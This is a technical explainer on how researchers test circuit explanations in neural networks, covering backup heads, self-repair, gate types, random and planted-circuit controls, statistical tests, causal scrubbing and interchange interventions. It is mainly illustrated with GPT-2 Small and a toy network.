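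All 26 heads in the IOI circuit passed, but a head only had to change the logit difference by 1% of the full model's value. Some heads had a much larger effect. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the logit difference was 0.24, and keeping one of them raised it to 1.01. One backup head barely passed. Even after the researchers had removed the name movers and the negative heads, removing this head only lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

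The score is an absolute value, so a head that makes the circuit worse at the task can also pass. This is reasonable for negative heads, which work against the right answer in the full model. But one of the three name movers also passed this way. With the other two already removed, removing it raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Passing the test therefore shows that a head has some influence, but not that it does the job its label describes.

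The test is also less useful when a model divides one job among many heads. Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones (*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*). About twenty heads copy the class of each example sentence to the label that follows it. No single head carried more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of them did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers. The top twenty together carried 64–92% of the effect, so a strict threshold for single heads could reject every head in a group that the model needs.

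### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the name. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit. Four behaved much like the original name movers, while the other four had more varied attention patterns.

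Any pruning method that ablates one component at a time fails on this kind of redundancy, because the name movers and the backups each score too low to be kept while the other group can still perform the task.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* reports the same behavior in a language model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout. The researchers ablated whole layers on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport a particular athlete played. In their examples, when they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of what the answer's logit had lost. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a possible explanation from theory, that training on data with a hierarchical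 structure tends to spread predictive power across several components.

Compensation by later parts of a model is known as self-repair. To measure it, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start from a head's direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to the logit of the right next word. If nothing else reacted, ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount. The shortfall is the self-repair:

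self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda resampled single heads in several models on ordinary text rather than on a narrow task. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

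Self-repair can happen without a backup taking over. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found this pattern in GPT-2 Small's negative heads. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, one of these heads lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it suppresses "love", which helps the model predict "war". In the IOI task, ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with much less to suppress. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair, while the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

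Normalization can also cause self-repair without any other component changing its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and all the other contributions count for more. For a head in the last layer, with no other components after it, the result is

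change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the logit was 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. For one head, on the words where it mattered most, resampling reduced S for 91% of the words and zero ablation reduced it for all of them.

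A gap in the completeness test may mean that the circuit lacks a backup component or a component that suppresses the answer. Part of the gap may also come from normalization, which isn't a component and so can't be added to the circuit.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it seems. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect, and only borderline components are likely to be misjudged. This argument holds only if self-repair is incomplete, as it usually is on ordinary text. But researchers mostly look for circuits in narrow tasks, and in IOI the repair was almost complete.

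### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Ablating A in a clean run of the toy network leaves the output at 5, so A looks useless. But restoring only A in a corrupted run raises the output from 1 to 5, so A looks like the whole mechanism. Inserting corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising, and inserting clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to sort a circuit's edges into three kinds of gate. The receiving component needs only one of its inputs in an OR gate and all of them in an AND gate, while in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. The table compares the toy network, which has an OR gate, with two variants.

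| Gate | Output | Ablate A in a clean run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4·min(1, a + b) + d | 5 → 5 | 1 → 5 |
| AND | 4·min(a, b) + d | 5 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2a + 2b + d | 5 → 3 | 1 → 3 |

When edges are tested one at a time, noising detects the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, while denoising detects those of OR and ADDER gates. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore run a pruning method in both directions. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit were much larger, it would include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit left out, and the method would mislabel them as AND.

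Most pruning methods use noising alone, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. As in the toy network, ACDC keeps only one of the interchangeable edges and EAP keeps none, though integrated gradients can detect both. Edge Pruning also keeps one, and which one depends on the starting values of its mask.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues checked their gate labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small by ablating one of the two edges into a component. With an OR gate, the component kept 96% of its effect on the output. With an AND gate it kept 4–8%, and with an ADDER gate about half. These results partly follow from the method, because the researchers had used similar interventions to assign the labels. The roles that Wang and colleagues had already assigned to the heads provide better evidence. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, as expected if the heads back each other up, while AND gates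 typically joined heads with different roles.

The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates depend heavily on the search method, so they can't be read as a property of the model. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of edges of each kind, while Edge Pruning found far more ADDER edges.

To find a more complete circuit, Chen, Zhu and colleagues search for the edges that minimize the sum of two errors:

- With clean activations in the circuit and corrupted ones everywhere else, how far is the output from the full model's clean output?
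- With corrupted activations in the circuit and clean ones everywhere else, how far is the output from the full model's corrupted output?

In the toy network, the circuit made of B alone has no error on the clean side. But when B is corrupted and everything else is clean, A keeps the output at 5 instead of letting it fall to 1. To remove this error, the search has to include both A and B.

The combined search takes at most about twice as much computation. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested it with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Ablating the resulting circuits damaged GPT-2 Small's performance more than ablating noising circuits of the same size, especially with EAP, and faithfulness stayed about the same. Circuits from different random seeds also became more alike, probably because the search no longer had to choose between interchangeable edges.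 The three labels don't cover every possible interaction. For example, comparing the two circuits can't identify an XOR gate, which is on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

### Why the necessity test is not enough

The usual test of the dependence claim, which ablates the circuit in the full model, is also called the necessity test. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also use it to measure completeness, because it avoids searching through millions of subsets. Its results were steadier too. Over five runs of ACDC, the necessity score averaged 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.13, while the incompleteness score averaged 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, even with 30 random sets K.

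But the necessity test can miss components that the completeness test would reveal. In the AND variant of the toy network, ablating A alone lowers the output from 5 to 1, so a circuit containing only A passes the necessity test perfectly. B is just as important, and without it the circuit outputs 1 on every input. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that a circuit can get the best possible necessity score with only one edge from each AND gate. The best possible faithfulness score needs only one edge from each OR gate. As with DiscoGP, good necessity scores are weaker evidence for circuits from their combined search, because the search's second error is very close to the necessity test.

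A circuit can even pass both the faithfulness and necessity tests and still be incomplete. Suppose that A and B in the toy network no longer detect the cue themselves, but receive it from an earlier component, E. Take the circuit made of E and A:

1. With everything else resampled from the corrupted input, the circuit outputs 5, so it is faithful.
2. Ablating E and A in the full model also cuts B off from the cue. The output falls to 1, so the circuit passes the necessity test.
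3. Ablating only A leaves the full model at 5, because E still passes the cue to B, but lowers the circuit's output to 1.

Only the last comparison, the completeness test, shows that B is missing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues consider each gate separately in their proof, so it doesn't cover backups that depend on the same earlier component.

The same problem affects attempts to find a backup circuit by removing the original one and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, reports such a search in four models. After the researchers removed the original circuit's edges, EAP-IG found no circuit among the remaining edges with faithfulness much above zero. They take this as evidence against a small, strong backup, but not against one that is spread over many edges or that a different search objective might find.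 The search could also miss a small backup that relies on the same early edges as the original circuit, just as B relies on E. Searching again after removing only the later edges could reveal such a backup.

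## Would a random or meaningless circuit pass the same tests?

A good test score is evidence for a circuit only if a wrong circuit would have scored worse. Researchers can't assume this, because pruning searches an enormous number of candidates and returns one that scores well. As controls, they run the same search or tests in cases where the right outcome is known, such as circuits picked at random, networks that never learned the task, or networks in which they planted a circuit.

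### How a search succeeds by luck

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of them, the number in the IOI circuit. If only one choice in 10²⁴ reproduced the behavior by accident, about 30,000 circuits would still do so.

Testing on new prompts reveals some of the circuits that passed by chance. A circuit that guesses between two answers has about a one in a million chance (1/2²⁰) of getting 20 prompts right. A search through ten million such circuits would find about ten with perfect scores, but each would get about half the answers right on new prompts.

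Other accidental circuits keep working on new inputs because they do compute the answer, although the full model doesn't rely on them. Early work on image classifiers showed that choosing which connections to keep can be enough to create a behavior, even in an untrained network. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues applied masks to networks whose weights were still at their random starting values. One masked network recognized 86% of handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues found a subnetwork of a large random network that classified photographs as accurately as ResNet-34, a well-known trained network.

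### Random circuits of equal size

The simplest control tests whether size alone explains a circuit's score. The researcher draws random circuits with as many components as the candidate and scores them in the same way. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, circuits that had just reached 85% faithfulness beat random sets of edges by 86 to 94 percentage points in four models. But random circuits don't always score near zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports faithfulness scores of about 0.1–0.2 for them on MMLU and ARC Challenge, two collections of multiple-choice questions, so a score of 0.2 on those questions is no evidence that a search has found anything. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* includes matched baselines, so this control now takes little effort.

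The result also depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits. A small set of edges chosen independently may contain no complete path from input to output, which makes it easy to outperform. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) avoid this by adding randomly chosen complete paths until the circuit is large enough.

### Five hypothesis tests

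Shi and colleagues turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Each test starts by assuming that a null hypothesis is true. They reject that hypothesis if the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme under it, is below 0.05.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic | The circuit passes if the null is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random input, the circuit beats the full model with a probability within 0.1 of one half | How far the share of inputs on which the circuit wins is from one half | Kept |
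| Independence | The complement's score on an input is unrelated to the full model's score | HSIC, a measure of dependence of any shape, compared with its value after shuffling the model's scores | Kept |
| Minimality | Removing this edge changes the score more than removing 90% of irrelevant edges does | Share of irrelevant edges with a smaller effect | Kept for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit has less than a 90% chance of being more faithful than a random circuit | Share of random circuits it beats | Rejected |
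| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit has at most a 90% chance of doing more harm than ablating a random one | Share of random circuits whose ablation does less harm | Rejected |

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, which nobody can identify in advance. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume it is irrelevant, and measure the effect of removing one of its edges. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times. Because they test many edges in each circuit, they divide the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of edges.

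The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled by Tracr. The others were the IOI circuit, the year-task circuit, and two circuits from small attention-only transformers. One of these last two completes Python documentation. The other, an induction circuit, continues repeated text, as in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the next token is "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
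|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year task | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper's main results list the Python circuit as passing the minimality test, but its appendix lists it as failing, with fewer than half of its edges distinguishable from irrelevant ones. In the equivalence test, the IOI circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3–10%. This test counts how often a circuit outperforms the model but not by how much, so a circuit could pass by being far too strong on half the inputs and far too weak on the rest.

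A circuit passes these three tests unless the data show a problem, so testing on fewer inputs makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real difference. The minimality test can also be too strict, because it removes one edge at a time and so can reject useful backups. This may explain part of the IOI circuit's failure. About 20% of that circuit's edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness, as could about half of the edges in the year-task circuit.

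The four circuits from trained models did much better against random circuits. The IOI and year-task circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. All four also passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits were drawn from the edges outside the circuit, but the Python circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model.

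One result casts doubt on the partial necessity test. On the IOI and year tasks, ablating the entire model by resampling did less harm than ablating the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm done by ablating a circuit can't establish its quality without other evidence.

### What beating 100 random circuits is worth

Suppose a circuit is more faithful than all 100 random circuits in a comparison. If it were just another random draw, each of the 101 circuits would be equally likely to come first, so

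p = 1/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.0099

With B random circuits, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). The sufficiency test has a different minimum because it uses a different null hypothesis. If the circuit had exactly a 90% chance of beating each random one, it would beat all 100 with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The test rejects that null at the 0.05 level if the circuit beats at least 96 of the 100.

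Neither calculation accounts for the search that produced the circuit. If a researcher draws 1,000 circuits at random, keeps the most faithful one, and compares it with 100 new random circuits, it has a 91% chance (1,000/1,100) of beating them all, because that is the chance that the best of the 1,100 circuits is among the first 1,000. The researcher would then report p ≈ 0.01 about nine times out of ten for a circuit found by guessing. Gradient-based pruning is a far more effective search than guessing, so almost any circuit it returns should beat random ones. Passing this test is therefore only weak evidence that the search found the full model's mechanism, though failing it is strong evidence against the circuit.

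### The same search with nothing to find

A fairer control repeats the whole search where there is no mechanism to recover. For example, the researcher could keep the trained network but make the task meaningless by shuffling the right answers among the prompts. This tests whether the search can memorize answers. Any circuit it finds should do no better than chance on new prompts.

A consistent but arbitrary rule is a harder control, because a circuit can keep following it on new prompts. In the John and Mary task, for example, the search could look for a circuit that always picks the alphabetically first name. If it found a small, accurate one, finding an equally small and accurate circuit for the real task would be weak evidence about how the full model works. Jacob Drori ran a nonsense task of this kind on weight-sparse transformers in 2026. The control is most relevant to searches that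 reward right answers. A search that rewards matching the full model's predictions would need a false target instead, such as the model's predictions for other prompts.

Another way to check is to keep the task but give the network random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this should be routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance.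 The correlations probably would not survive a correction for multiple tests. The harder cases are results that clearly beat chance but are no better than those from a random network. The paper also cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations, even in random networks.

If the researcher runs the full search on B random networks and the trained network's circuit outscores every circuit found in them, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), which accounts for the search. Twenty random networks are enough for p = 1/21, just below 0.05. If the search learns a mask, the researcher has to train a new mask on each network. Edge Pruning needed 46 minutes for the John and Mary task with 200 examples, so 20 control searches would take about 15 hours at that rate.

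*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* nevertheless calls beating a random network a low bar. A search could draw on the large amount of information about language in a trained network to build a circuit that the full model never uses, and that circuit could easily beat any found in random networks. Less drastic controls keep more of the training. Researchers can reset a single block of layers, apply a random rotation to the activations at one layer, or run the search on a checkpoint saved partway through training. None of these controls helps researchers choose between two circuits that both work, such as A and D or B and D in the toy network.

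### Networks with a planted circuit

The opposite control checks whether a method succeeds when there is a circuit to find. Tracr's compiled transformers allow this check because their correct circuits are known. Both Tracr circuits passed the three strict tests of Shi and colleagues, although the equivalence test couldn't really be run on them because the circuits performed identically to the full models. But even in a compiled model such as X-Proportion, the correct circuit depends on the ablation method.

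Compiled weights don't look much like trained ones. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, is meant to be more realistic because its models are trained to implement a chosen circuit. Geng and colleagues used ten of these models. They made altered copies of each planted circuit by replacing between one component and 75% of its components with others from outside the circuit. They then applied their ranking test to pairs of these circuits.

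With resampling, faithfulness was usually higher for the better circuit, but it could fail badly with zero ablation. On one task, the circuit that did worse on new prompts scored higher in 72% of the comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the worse circuit gave the full model's answer an average of 61 percentage points less often. This failure comes from the scoring, because the planted circuit is known and no search was involved.

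Geng and colleagues also ran four search methods on the same models. EAP-IG's circuits did at least as well as the planted one on all ten tasks, with an average agreement with the full model of at least 99.7%. On one task they reached 100%, while the planted circuit of the same size reached 97.8%. So a circuit can reproduce a model's answers better than the mechanism researchers built into the model.

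Success on planted circuits carries over only partly to ordinary trained models. Under resampling, the KL divergence misranked 8.7% of pairs of discovered circuits in InterpBench, compared with 18.0% in pretrained language models. The search methods also ranked differently, with EAP-IG having the fewest misranked pairs of the four methods in InterpBench (2.5%) but the most in pretrained models (24.4%). Some of that difference may come from ties, which count as correct rankings and are common when many circuits score 100%.

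Methods may also do better on InterpBench for other reasons. Geng and colleagues used only planted circuits that reproduced their original outputs under all three types of ablation. These circuits matched their models on at least 97% of new prompts, while the published circuit for Python documentation matched its model on 34% in the same test. Trained models also have backup and negative heads that a planted circuit may lack. A method that fails on planted circuits is therefore unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but one that succeeds still needs testing on the model it is meant to explain.

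### MechRL's three checks

Some recent work combines several controls. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program by trial and error to cut edges from GPT-2 Small, rewarding it for small, faithful circuits. After training on 12 behaviors, the program looked for circuits for seven new ones without further training. Khadka worried that these circuits might be ways of exploiting the reward, and checked them in three ways:

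- Ground-truth recovery: does the circuit contain the components that earlier researchers named for the behavior?
- Necessity: does the behavior collapse when the circuit is ablated in the full model?
- Specificity: is a random circuit of the same size unfaithful?

The circuits contained 42 of the 44 named components across six behaviors. The seventh behavior, naming a country's capital, has no published circuit to compare with. On a scale where the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0, the full model without the circuit scored between −0.05 and 0.04, and the random circuits all scored 0.00.

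The recovery result is weaker evidence than it seems because these circuits are large. The pronoun-choice circuit has 628 edges in a graph of 158 nodes, and it contained all seven named components. Since each edge has two ends, that averages about eight edge ends per node. If a component counts as recovered when any of its edges survives, a random circuit of that size would also recover nearly all of them. Reporting the recovery rate of random circuits, or penalizing extra components, would make the check much stronger. For comparison, ACDC found a circuit for the same behavior with 67 edges and a faithfulness of 0.94.

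The specificity check has a similar problem. The program didn't search all of the roughly 32,000 edges, only the 3,000 that EAP-IG scored highest. Khadka notes that any large enough subset of these is already faithful enough to reach the target. A random draw from all the edges would lack this preselection, so the program's circuit could beat it because of EAP-IG's scoring rather than the program's own choices. Khadka also ran a harder comparison, against the same number of edges from the top of EAP-IG's ranking. The program's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviors, which is better evidence that the program had learned something about choosing edges.

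### A control for retraining

Claims that one network has simpler circuits than another need a different control, because the retraining that often follows compression can itself change a network's internals. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) separated the effects of pruning and retraining in DeiT-III, a vision transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights, retrained it, and compared it with a dense copy (one with all its weights) that received the same retraining.

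Zhang then extracted circuits for 100 kinds of image, such as the American alligator. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions about whether an image belonged to the class, including its mistakes, with everything else mean-ablated. Two precautions kept the comparison fair:

- Zhang trimmed the circuits so that all the models' circuits for a class reproduced their models equally well. Otherwise a circuit could look simpler merely because it was less accurate.
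- Zhang limited how much normalization could amplify the surviving activations. Without this limit, circuits from the dense model and the 70%-pruned ones lost far more accuracy than those from the 90%-pruned ones, which made pruned circuits look smaller.

Circuits made up a slightly larger share of the nodes in the pruned models than in the original dense model, where they averaged 15.0%. The increase was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points across the four main pruned models. In a separate comparison that included the control, retraining alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. The pruned models' circuits had about a third to a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. The circuits didn't take up a smaller share of the weights that remained.

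It is less certain that pruning slightly enlarges circuits than that it fails to shrink them. When Zhang ablated nodes by resampling instead of using means, circuits in one of the 90%-pruned models were no longer measurably larger than the dense model's. Pruned circuits were not measurably smaller in any setting Zhang tested. The study covers two related image models pruned after training, so it doesn't contradict the finding that language models trained with sparse weights from the start have small circuits.

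These circuits also agreed with their models more often than random circuits of the same size did, on 89–90% of test images against at most 68%. Zhang also tested whether each circuit contained what its class depends on, using a dense model with 70% of its weights removed and no retraining. For each class, Zhang put back the deleted weights inside that class's circuit and measured how much of the lost performance returned. With one pruning method, this undid 93% of the damage. Restoring as many weights from random nodes, from other classes' circuits, or from those the pruning method had scored about equally undid at most 42%. Restoring weights chosen by the best of five scores designed to find weights important to the class undid 65%. The circuit's lead over this last control is smaller but more convincing, because those weights were also chosen for their importance to the class.

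The retrained dense model mattered even more for measurements of single neurons. A score for how well neurons distinguish one class from the rest fell from 0.853 in the original model to 0.791 in a retrained model with 70% of its weights removed. But it fell further, to 0.773, in the dense copy that Zhang retrained without pruning, so the first drop isn't evidence that pruning made the neurons less specialized.

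## Does the circuit compute its answer as the full model does?

A circuit can match the full model on every test prompt and beat every random control but still reach its answers through different steps. To check the steps, researchers change intermediate values and see whether the network responds as their explanation predicts. They therefore have to state what each part computes, as well as which parts matter.

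### A match that holds only on familiar inputs

Suppose again that A in the toy network recognizes the cue by its color and B by its outline. Every prompt in the task distribution has both or neither, so the full model, y = 4·min(1, a + b) + d, and the simplified network, y = 4b + d, give the same output on all of them. On a new input with the right color but the wrong outline, a = 1 and b = 0, and the full model gives 5 while the simplified one gives 1.

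More prompts from the same distribution would not reveal the difference, because color and outline go together in those too. A researcher who replaces a network with a simpler one needs test inputs that separate features found together in the original data. Agreement on such inputs is better evidence than agreement on inputs like the original data, but it is still only evidence about outputs.

### Causal scrubbing

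The best-known procedure for testing a stated mechanism is *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A hypothesis in this procedure has three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a second graph of what the researcher thinks the model computes, and a correspondence that pairs each node of the second graph with a node of the first. The hypothesis implies that any unpaired node of the model does not matter.

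In the team's example, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of those two is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C are irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number greater than 3, so replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other should not change the model's output.

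The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. Start at the output. For each component feeding into it that the hypothesis names, pick another random input on which that component's stated value is the same as on the reference input.
3. For the components feeding into it that the hypothesis leaves out, pick one random input and insert their activations from it.
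4. Treat each input picked in step 2 as the new reference for its component, and work backward in the same way to the model's input.
5. Compute the output from all these substituted activations, average the performance over many reference inputs, and compare it with the full model's.

If the hypothesis is right, the swaps scrub away only information the model doesn't use, and performance stays the same.

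Suppose the hypothesis is that only B carries the cue in the toy network, and the dataset is half clean and half corrupted. For a clean reference input, B's activation comes from another clean input, so b = 1 and the output is 5 regardless of A. For a corrupted reference input, b = 0, but A's activation comes from a random input. Half the time this gives a = 1 and raises the output from 1 to 5. The scrubbed network therefore matches the full model on 75% of inputs. If the dataset had contained only clean inputs, it would have matched on all of them, and the error in the hypothesis would have gone unnoticed.

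Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It hypothesized that two heads test whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. The team scored the result on a scale where 100% is the full model's error and 0% is its error when the right answers are shuffled. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the performance when it included an account of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it included an account of the third head instead, and 72% when it included both. Each added detail allows more swaps, with up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so a more specific hypothesis has more chances to fail.

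The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a two-layer language model. The standard explanation is that such a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. On text chosen because induction should help there, this explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. The team then revised it, for example by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and recovered 86%. Some of that gain came from allowing information to flow along more paths, which also makes the explanation more complicated.

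### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behavior unchanged. With interchange interventions, researchers can also make a swap that should change the output and check that it changes as predicted. The method is part of the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers used an early version in 2020 to explain how transformers handle negation when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

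The researcher writes the explanation as a small causal model and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. A test then needs two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the network on the source input and record the activation of the chosen part.
2. Run the network on the base input with that activation inserted.
3. Do the same in the causal model, giving the matching variable its value on the source input.
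4. Compare the two outputs.

The causal model is a correct abstraction of the network only if the two outputs agree for every base, source and set of variables swapped. Researchers usually test a sample of swaps. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the percentage of swaps on which the outputs agree. It counts a causal model that scores 100% as a faithful explanation, but only under the interventions tested.

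The table shows both methods applied to three hypotheses about the toy network. The middle columns give the output each hypothesis predicts after a swap, and the last column gives the share of outputs that still match the full model's after causal scrubbing.

| Hypothesis | Corrupted B in a clean run | Clean B in a corrupted run | Match after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B carries the cue | 1 | 5 | 75% |
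| A and B are both needed | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Either A or B is enough | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| *Full model, measured* | *5* | *5* | |

If only B carried the cue, inserting B's corrupted value into a clean run would lower the output to 1. The full model's output stays at 5 because A is still active, so the hypothesis is false. Inserting B's clean value into a corrupted run would not have revealed the error.

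Causal scrubbing doesn't distinguish between the other two hypotheses. A and B always agree in the data, so both hypotheses treat the same inputs as equivalent and permit the same swaps. A commenter on Redwood Research's post pointed out the underlying reason, that causal scrubbing never compares the network's output with the hypothesis's output. An interchange intervention distinguishes between the two hypotheses by making A and B disagree, but it also puts the network in a state that no real prompt produces. In larger networks, such states can be misleading.

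### A patch that opens a dormant path

Language models often spread one piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore may swap only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons:

patched activation = base activation + (p_source − p_base) · v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and p is how far each activation extends along it. Distributed alignment search finds v by training it until the swap has the predicted effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this training can find a direction the model doesn't use.

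Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit passes the input on to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and the swap is along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. A successful swap of the input should also produce 5, but here the third unit is still at 1. The output changed because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and swapping along v uses that difference to make the second unit nonzero.

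Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task. The output of the S-inhibition heads in effect steers the name movers away from either the first or the second name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. The researchers trained one direction in this block and another in the residual stream just after it, both to carry the position of the names. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates. The table shows how much of the logit difference each swap removed. At 100%, the model gives the right and wrong names equal logits on average, and above 100% it gives the wrong name the higher logit.

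| What the researchers swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP block, the disconnected part is what the block's output weights cancel. For the residual stream, it is what the name movers' attention doesn't read. The residual stream gives similar results in all three rows, as expected if the direction carries the information the model uses. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the entire block slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

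### Is the dormant path an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They consider such directions facts about how a network represents information, and think a good method should find them. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because directions that everyone accepts fail it. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit alone is the right one, but part of it is disconnected in the technical sense. When they removed that part, the swap kept only 20% of its effect.

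Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and the 20% figure comes from not scaling it back to length 1. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it looks better than the right one. With scaling, both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along that direction gives the full effect. Either way, this test doesn't identify the misleading direction in the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the two directions.

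The evidence from GPT-2 Small has a different weakness. The swap in the MLP block removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components normally contribute to the answer, so one that shifts it halfway matters, and three like it would reliably change it. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only have learned to return the second fact's answer, and wouldn't work for other facts.

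Swapping the MLP block's whole activation avoids most of this dispute. If the block normally passed on the position of the names, the swap should push the model toward the wrong name, but it doesn't. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the block might contain two copies of the information that cancel out. That would be real structure, but anyone relying on a diagram that shows the block carrying the signal would still wrongly expect the swap to push the model toward the wrong name.

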